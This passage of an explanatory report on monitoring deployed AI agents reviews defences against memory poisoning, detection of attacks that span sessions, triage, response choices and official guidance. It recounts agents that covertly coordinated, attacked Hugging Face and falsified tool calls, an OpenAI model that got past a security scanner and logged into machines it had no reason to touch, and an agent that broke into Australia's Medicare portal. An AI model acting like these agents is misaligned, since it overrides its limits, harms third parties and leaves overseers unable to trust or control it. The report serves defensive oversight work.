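Sanitisation did better than the filter overall, mainly because it stopped most of the simplest attacks. It did worse at level 2, where an attack works only if the agent retrieves several planted fragments together. Neither defence harmed ordinary work much, but over a quarter of responses still went wrong with sanitisation. These figures measure how often the agent was misled, not how many false entries a defence detected, so they can't replace the true-positive and false-positive rates an operator would need.

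A natural alternative is to rank memories partly by how far their source can be trusted. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested this by adding false statements to an established memory benchmark. The ranking used a weighted sum, which can be written as:

$$\text{rank score} = \text{similarity} + \lambda \cdot \text{trust}$$

The defence worked in one condition, where most of the untrusted content was harmless. In another, it was statistically indistinguishable from no defence ($p = 0.80$). According to the paper, no value of the weight $\lambda$ is usable with the measured similarity scores.

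An invented example shows why the weight is hard to set. In April, the false note has a similarity of 0.90 and a trust value of 0, while an older note with the correct account has a similarity of 0.80 and a trust value of 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the false note ranks higher, at 0.90 to 0.85. If $\lambda$ is 0.2, the correct note ranks higher, at 1.00 to 0.90. But at 0.2, a barely relevant note from a trusted source, with a similarity of 0.75, would also outrank a useful email with a similarity of 0.90. The agent would ignore much of what suppliers and customers tell it.

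*Utility Under Attack* also criticises the usual measure, the share of attacks that work. A memory that has become useless can score well on it, because an agent that retrieves nothing helpful may not retrieve the false statement either. Tests should therefore also report how well the agent does its ordinary work, both with and without an attack.

*DriftGuard* (2026) instead scores a memory by whether changing it would change what the agent does. A strange-looking note scores low if it is irrelevant to the current task, while an ordinary-looking one can score high. In the invoice example, the note about account 9020 would score high if removing it changed where the money goes, which it probably would. But a true note about a change of bank would score high for the same reason. The score is therefore better for choosing which memories to verify than for showing which are false.

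### Harm spread over several sessions

There is less evidence on detecting harm that builds up across sessions, and it comes from constructed scenarios. *Magnet* (2026) tested nine models on harmful tasks divided into parts that look harmless separately. It covered two kinds of harm and delivered the same parts in a single message, over several messages in one session, or in separate sessions, so any difference in the results should come from the way the parts were delivered. The agents had no memory, so the study doesn't cover cases like the April payments.

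*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces a benchmark for detectors that work across sessions. It covers 26 types of attack, which accumulate small steps, combine pieces from different sessions, hide where material came from, or plant something for a later reader. A fixed rule tied to an identity determines whether each attack counts as a violation, so the benchmark doesn't rely on a language model to judge what is harmful.

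Its most demanding part has 12 scenarios that are undetectable within any single session. A program softened the wording of each message until this was true, but left the details that connect the sessions unchanged. The scenarios therefore test whether a detector can find the connection, although real traces may be harder to match because a file or an account could appear under another name. With only 12 scenarios, a detector that caught all of them could still plausibly miss a quarter of similar attacks.

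### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed public account of tracing many agents through their records. It covers an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a security benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to use shared software as a message board. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

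Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, most of them very long. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report.

The investigators used the board to check whether they had enough transcripts. They drew a random sample of 100 messages and searched the transcripts for the actions that produced them. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. METR estimates that its transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the board's activity, but contain only a little over 90 per cent of the activity itself. Some transcripts broke off early, and others had gaps because an agent's environment had been reset.

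The same method had earlier exposed a serious gap in the evidence. OpenAI had first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR traced 15 messages about the attack, it could match only three to transcripts in this set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that its search had captured only roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then selected transcripts by a simpler criterion, whether the agent had used the board at all.

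The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and assumed that the entries in between were evenly spaced. If entry 40 dates from 10:00 and entry 60 from 10:10, entry 50 is estimated at 10:05, even if entry 41 was a program that ran for nine minutes. In about 139,000 tests on known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. But most known times were close to others, which made the test easier, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off.

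The agents were also hard to identify because they chose their own names on the board. METR was unsure whether each name belonged to one agent until the larger set of transcripts showed that it usually did. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, and 19 agents later began to sign messages cryptographically, though they signed only 429 in the period METR examined. A signature showed only that the same key had been used before, since nobody had verified who first claimed the name.

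The investigators could also reconstruct who gave work to whom. One agent passed its notes to another that had the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that led back to it. A trace that links only parents and official sub-agents would probably not have shown these connections, because OpenAI had started the agents separately. Finding them requires a record of the messages between agents.

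From the agents' reasoning, METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Several other questions remained open:

- A large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, including those coordinating the attack. METR doesn't know why.
- At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained tool calls that agents had falsified. The ones METR found were small, obvious tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find.
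- OpenAI replaced the shared software on 6 July, which erased the messages on an earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before that date.
- By 19 July, agents had gained enough access to alter the later board, and OpenAI made its copy the next day. METR considers significant changes unlikely but can't rule them out.

There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and it described a plainly deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive. METR found no case in which the model lied, but is not confident that it would have noticed. The figure of 700 participants comes from this model's classification of the transcripts, so it is less certain than the tracing of the 100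 messages.

### The cost to privacy

Linking sessions reveals more about a person than the sessions do separately. One conversation with a personal agent may mention a prescription, another a loan and a third a job application, and a linked record combines all three. Jenkins and colleagues warn that such records can be a form of surveillance, and that others with access to the data may use it for a different purpose.

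An operator can reduce this drawback by limiting what it links. The cumulative score requires only one number per user, stored under a code computed with a secret key, so the monitor can add up suspicion without keeping the conversations. But an investigator responding to an alarm would then have only the number and no evidence. A reasonable compromise is to keep traces longer for sessions that scored above the allowance $k$ and delete the rest on the normal schedule.

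Changing the key regularly would protect users further, since nobody could link their sessions over long periods. But if the key changed after every three sessions, the total would start again each time and the alarm in the earlier example would never sound. The operator has to decide over how long a period it needs to detect patterns, and keep each key for at least that long.

Access to the linked records can also have different levels. Chan and colleagues distinguish between summary statistics, records without names and records that identify people. They also distinguish between access to all records and access to specific records on request. An investigator of the April payments could receive the accounts agent's two relevant sessions without seeing the rest of the company's mailbox. Chan and colleagues cite financial regulation as a precedent for full identification in high-risk cases.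 The US commodity markets regulator collects personal information on traders who exceed a certain volume so that it can combine their activity across accounts and brokers.

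## Monitoring from first tests to retirement

An agent needs different monitoring at different stages. During testing, nobody yet knows what its normal work looks like, but a mistake should damage only a copy of the real system. After release, the operator has plenty of traces but much less time to look at each one. The table shows what monitoring does at each stage for the accounts agent.

| Stage | What monitoring does | Accounts agent |
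|---|---|---|
| Testing | Collects traces and sets limits | Pays invented invoices in a copy of the payment system |
| Limited release | Examines every run closely | Prepares payments that one employee approves |
| Ordinary use | Sorts alerts and responds to them | Asks the user before paying a new account |
| Change of model, tool or permission | Rebuilds the baseline | Old and new versions process the same 200 invoices |
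| Retirement | Confirms that access has ended and keeps evidence | Any request from the old login raises an alarm |

### Testing the agent and its monitor

Developers use test runs to collect the first traces for a behavioural baseline. They also write the record of the task and decide what the agent may do without asking. NCSC-NZ recommends testing in an isolated environment, at several levels of autonomy, and with changes such as a new tool or the presence of other agents. It also warns that agents may behave differently during an evaluation. Developers should therefore still begin with a limited release after clean test runs.

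The monitor needs testing too. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, is a voluntary guide to incidents in which AI agents exceed their limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies recommend that operators attack their own monitors, using both people and AI systems, and place canaries in the agent's environment. A canary is a decoy that no legitimate task requires, such as a fake supplier record in a folder the accounts agent has no reason to open. If the agent opens it, something is wrong with either the agent or its access rights. A canary should cause few false alarms, but it detects only an agent that touches it. Developers can also open a canary themselves to measure how long a person takes to respond.

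### How long a limited release should last

NCSC-NZ recommends phased deployment, in which an agent gets more access and autonomy as operators learn its limits, and less after failures. The accounts agent might only prepare payments at first, and later pay small invoices by itself.

Operators can estimate how many runs they need before each step. If a failure occurs in a share $p$ of runs and the monitor catches it with probability $d$, the chance of detecting it at least once in $n$ runs is:

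$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

For this to reach 95 per cent, $n$ has to be about $3/(pd)$. If one run in 500 fails, a perfect monitor needs about 1,500 runs. A monitor that catches 73 per cent of failures, like the tuned gate and auditor described earlier, needs about 2,050. With that monitor, a limited release of 200 runs would miss the failure about three times in four. The formula also assumes that early users give the agent the same kinds of task as later users do, which often won't be true.

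### A full cycle at OpenAI

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model covers one limited release, from the first failures to restored access. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas previous models usually stopped and returned to the user. This persistence led to failures that the existing evaluations had not covered.

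The model published results outside the permitted channel and also tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, it got past the scanner. It stated this purpose openly in both its reasoning and its comments to the user.

OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It found that improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behaviour in real use. It also found that its models became worse at retaining instructions during long runs, and trained the model to retain them better.

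The new monitor checks the whole run so far for signs that the model is getting around a user's restriction or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect the actions and let the work continue if the alarm was false. This saves reviewers' time, but the user wants the task finished and may approve too quickly. Claude Code's users accept nearly every permission prompt, so it would be better for an operator to send the most serious pauses to someone else.

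To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the internal environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI describes all the misses as low-severity. It did not publish the number of replays or a detection rate. In a hypothetical set of 20 replays, if the safeguards caught the unwanted action in 16, the measured rate would be 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent.

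The replays also didn't reproduce the original runs exactly, because the model's behaviour varies and OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the environments perfectly. OpenAI already knew about these failures when it built the safeguards, so the safeguards would probably work less well on a new kind of failure.

In one of the low-severity misses, the model logged in to other machines belonging to its user, and tried to log in to those of other employees, without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end, but the command timed out. The second miss seems to have been rated low partly because of that lucky timeout. Operators who use severity to decide what to fix should also consider what an action could have done.

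OpenAI then restored limited access. It had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks before it published the account, though this is reassuring only if the monitor would have detected one. The first version of the safeguards was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI was still reducing unnecessary interruptions. The result covers only this deployment, and earlier the same month, agents in an OpenAI security benchmark had attacked Hugging Face.

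### Sorting alerts in ordinary use

Once an agent is in ordinary use, reviewers have to triage its alerts, which means deciding which to handle first. They might start by checking whether the agent is still running and whether anyone can still undo the action. A suspicious transfer that leaves the bank at six in the evening should come before a strange mailbox search, even if the search has a higher suspicion score.

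In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its internal coding agents. The monitor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning. It covers 99.9 per cent of the agents' traffic, and higher-severity cases go to human reviewers within 30 minutes. The news site IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal.

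A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, which a small team can handle. But an alert count doesn't show how many incidents the monitor missed. The uncovered traffic came mainly from custom and local setups, so it isn't a random sample, and a problem specific to those setups could go unseen. If there were 20 million runs, the uncovered 0.1 per cent would be 20,000 runs.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as others. A critic objected that employee reports are a weak test of a monitor. Employees report what they notice, and those incidents are probably easy for a monitor to find too. Suppose 50 obvious and 50 hidden incidents occur, and employees report 20 of the obvious ones. A monitor that catches all the obvious incidents and 10 hidden ones has caught everything employees reported, but only 60 per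 cent of all incidents.

The critic asked how well the monitor detects attempts designed to evade it. An OpenAI researcher who worked on the monitor replied that the model would first have to devise such an attempt, and that the monitor would probably detect the planning in the model's reasoning. The researcher added that testing the monitor against such attempts was a high priority. The argument about planning is weaker now than it was in March, because OpenAI has since described GPT-6 Astra as less monitorable.

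Another objection was that the monitor resembles the agents it monitors. If a model had a hidden goal, a monitor built on the same model might share that goal and raise no alert. The researcher accepted that OpenAI needs to watch for and measure collusion, but argued that its most capable models are currently the best monitors, partly because the main problem so far has been an obsession with completing the task. The researcher also said that OpenAI checks each run several times with different monitors, including older models.

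More monitors help only if they make different mistakes. If two monitors each miss 20 per cent of incidents and their misses are independent, 4 per cent of incidents will get past both, but if they miss the same incidents, the figure stays at 20 per cent. Models from one company share much of their training, so the real figure probably lies in between. OpenAI could measure this figure by planting known incidents and counting those that every monitor misses.

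### Correcting an agent while it works

Some problems can be handled without a human reviewer. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that detects when a coding agent has gone wrong and sends it a correction. The researchers first read hundreds of runs that users had marked with a "dislike" button and sorted the problems into three categories. They then used language-model classifiers to look for these problems in about 42,800 real runs from five weeks.

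| Category | Share of runs | Recovered, one correction | Recovered, several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification drift: ignored instructions | 16.0% | 87.8% (both kinds of drift) | 78.5% (both kinds of drift) |
| Specification drift: unrequested changes | 6.6% | See above | See above |
| Reasoning problems: endless loops | 5.2% | 94.3% | 73.8% |
| Tool call failures | 14.0% | 91.6% | 87.9% |
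| Any of these | 29.2% | 90.9% | 79.1% |

The shares add up to more than 29.2 per cent because one run can have several problems. The researchers required the classifiers to have a precision of at least 80 per cent. If one flag in five were wrong, the correctly flagged runs would make up about 23 per cent of the total. The classifiers may also have missed some problems.

Wink reads the run so far at fixed intervals, without making the agent wait. For example, if the agent keeps rereading a file that hasn't changed, Wink adds a note to the agent's context telling it to use the copy already in its history. The user can't see the correction, which avoids distraction but also hides that the agent went wrong.

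The recovery rates overstate how well the corrections work. A language model judged recovery by reading up to 15 steps after each correction, and a manual check of tens of runs found that about 86 per cent of its "recovered" labels were right. An agent that fails to recover may receive another correction, so the group with only one correction probably contains the easier cases. Some agents would also have recovered without a correction. Nanda and colleagues noticed that delayed corrections sometimes arrived after the agent had already recovered.

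The comparisons with a control group are better evidence. In one experiment, Wink found problems in 18.6 per cent of its checks when it only watched, and in 15.1 per cent when it also sent corrections. In a separate 15-day trial, the researchers turned Wink on for half of the traffic. In that half, engineers intervened 4.2 per cent less often per session, sessions used 5.3 per cent fewer tokens, and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29 to 5.07 per cent. These averages include sessions in which Wink sent no correction, so the effect on the sessions that needed help was presumably larger.

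A correction works only if the agent follows it. In a sample of runs that didn't recover, the agent had ignored the correction in 37 per cent. Wink therefore suits correcting loops and wrong tool arguments, but is a poor way to stop a payment. The study took place only at Meta. It dealt with failures of competence, so it provides no evidence about agents under attack.

### Choosing a response

A monitor can send an alert or respond in other ways, and these responses differ in how quickly they limit harm and how much they disrupt legitimate work.

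| Response | Delay before it limits harm | Interruption of harmless runs | Reviewer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Until someone reads the log, perhaps months | None | None at first, but a later investigation can take weeks |
| Alert | Until a reviewer acts | None | A few minutes per alert |
| Pause | None, if the monitor pauses before the action | The agent waits for a decision | A few minutes, at short notice |
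| Stop | None, if the monitor stops before the action | The agent loses unfinished work | An investigation and a restart |
| Roll back | Begins after the harm | Later work may be lost too | The most, because someone must find every effect |

An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds makes 180 calls in the time a person takes to do a quick, 30-minute review. An alert with a 30-minute review is therefore useful for a long run that is slowly going wrong, but a payment needs to wait until someone has reviewed it.

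The choice also depends on how often flags are right. Let $q$ be the precision, $L$ the loss that a timely response prevents, and $c$ the cost of the response to a harmless run, including the reviewer's time. The response is worthwhile on average if:

$$qL > (1 - q)\,c$$

Suppose 1.2 per cent of flags are right, as in the earlier example with rare harm, and a fraudulent run would lose 20,000 euros. The expected benefit of acting on a flag is then 240 euros. That justifies a pause that costs 10 euros, but not stopping the agent and leaving suppliers unpaid, which costs 500 euros. If precision rose to 5 per cent, the expected benefit would be 1,000 euros and stopping the agent would also be worthwhile.

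NCSC-NZ also recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. The accounts agent could then still read invoices and prepare payments, but not send them. Restricting an agent is often better than stopping it completely, and is also useful when a monitor fails. According to The Vanguard USA, the October practices call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering, so operators should decide in advance which actions an agent may take while its monitor is down.

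ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that workshop participants said isolating one computer may not completely stop an agent, because the agent can have access to many connected services. The operator then has to revoke the agent's credentials (its passwords and access keys) at each service.

A rollback can restore files or return the agent to an earlier version, but it can't make people forget what they have read. OpenAI's long-running model published its results in a GitHub pull request, which OpenAI quickly closed. Several participants in the benchmark had already seen the method by then, and OpenAI lists six later record submissions that cite it.

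### Twelve weeks from access to notification

A case in Australia shows how long detection and notification can take when a monitor doesn't stop an agent during the run. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to parliament. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an evaluation. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

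| Event | Date in Australia | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 10 September | 83 |
| Services Australia finds the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Services Australia confirms the vulnerability | 15 September | 88 |

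The 84-day delay before notification reported in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* runs from the US date of access to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the delay was 83 days.

Up to 54 of these days passed before OpenAI discovered the incident in a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A live monitor might have intervened much sooner, because the agent had failed to get the data elsewhere and then met repeated blocks at the portal. The 99.9 per cent coverage OpenAI reported in March would not necessarily have helped, because that figure was for coding agents. OpenAI could find the incident in August only because it had kept the traces for more than 30 days.

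At least another 29 days passed before OpenAI told the agency. OpenAI said it was validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The need to check facts is a good reason to delay publicly describing a weakness that others could exploit, but a much weaker reason to delay privately warning the portal's owner, who could have helped with the checks and started repairs.

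The email then sat for almost 36 hours in a public inbox that staff checked once a day. This was the shortest delay and the easiest to prevent, for example with a direct contact for urgent reports. Operators should measure the time to detection, notification and response separately, because a better monitor shortens only the time to detection.

### Rebuilding the baseline after a change

A new model, tool or permission can make an old baseline misleading. Nanda and colleagues give figures for this from a comparison of two models in Meta's coding agent.

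| Problem | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored instructions | 18.7% | 13.2% |
| Unrequested changes | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| Endless loops | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| Tool call failures | 11.0% | 11.1% |

All the differences except the last are statistically significant, although users may have given the two models different tasks. Opus 4.5 followed instructions better but got stuck in loops more often. A company with 1,000 runs a day would average about 36 loops instead of 22. That is about three standard deviations above the old average, so a typical alert would go off on roughly half the days even if nothing was wrong.

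An improvement can also hide a new problem. The number of runs with ignored instructions would fall from about 187 a day to 132. If an attack then caused 50 more such runs each day, the total would be 182, still below the old average, and an alert based on that average would not go off.

Before switching models, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same tasks and compare their traces. The operator should then set new thresholds and keep the old baseline for investigating earlier runs. While the new baseline is small, the agent can return to limited release. A change is also a good time to check permissions. In an example from NCSC-NZ, a company reviewed a purchasing agent's broad access only at deployment, and an attacker could later use that access to approve payments.

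After an incident, the safeguards need checking as well as the agent. As The Vanguard USA reports, the October practices recommend confirming that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work before anyone restarts the agent.

### Retiring an agent

Turning off an agent's main program may leave its passwords, scheduled jobs and sub-agents active. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key that isn't listed. It also favours credentials that expire when a job ends, so that access doesn't depend on someone remembering to revoke it.

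Monitoring becomes simpler after an agent is retired, because any activity is now abnormal. If a payment request comes from the accounts agent's old login, either the company forgot to turn something off or someone else is using the login. The operator should keep monitoring the old identity for some time and never give it to a successor.

After an agent is retired, investigators may still need evidence about its work, so the company that ran it should keep the traces together with the versions of the task record, the model and tool versions, the instructions and the agent's memory. ExecutiveGov notes that an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators can't count on reproducing an incident. The October practices recommend preserving the model weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and the working environment as far as an investigation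 requires. A company that rents its model can't preserve the weights itself, so its contract would have to require the provider to do so.

NCSC-NZ also recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it. This matters when an agent is retired, because someone may delete its files during routine cleanup. The privacy limits described earlier still apply, so the operator should set a date for deleting evidence that isn't needed for an investigation.

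### Current official guidance

The guidance that NCSC-NZ published with its partner agencies in May 2026 is the broadest of the current government documents on agents. It recommends that monitors use rules or behavioural baselines to trigger alerts or pauses, that operators compare an agent's current objectives with the approved ones before it acts, and that agents' reports be checked against system logs. It also recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. The guidance gives no target detection rates or response times. It tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which might rule out an agent that pays invoices by itself.

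The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The document uses the term "super intelligence" agents, but defines it broadly enough to include the agents described here. Its central concept is the control incident, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits or security measures.

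National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that this definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection, which the agencies count as instructed. The Medicare case seems to fit the definition. The invoice run probably would not fit if a thief had planted the notice, even though the company would lose the same amount of money. Operators therefore should not use the definition to decide which incidents their monitors need to catch.

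The practices also recommend coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government, but Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that they leave victims dangerously exposed. The Medicare case gives this some support, because Services Australia learned of the intrusion only from OpenAI, and a voluntary practice can't guarantee such a warning.

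There is still no agreed standard for monitoring agents in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarises three NIST workshops and 87 papers. Workshop participants said it was often unclear what to monitor, or what to do once a monitor found an anomaly. They also questioned how human review could keep up as systems grow. The October practices address part of the second problem, mainly for AI developers. NIST is also preparing sets of security controls for AI systems, and its list of proposed uses has separate entries for single agents and groups of agents.
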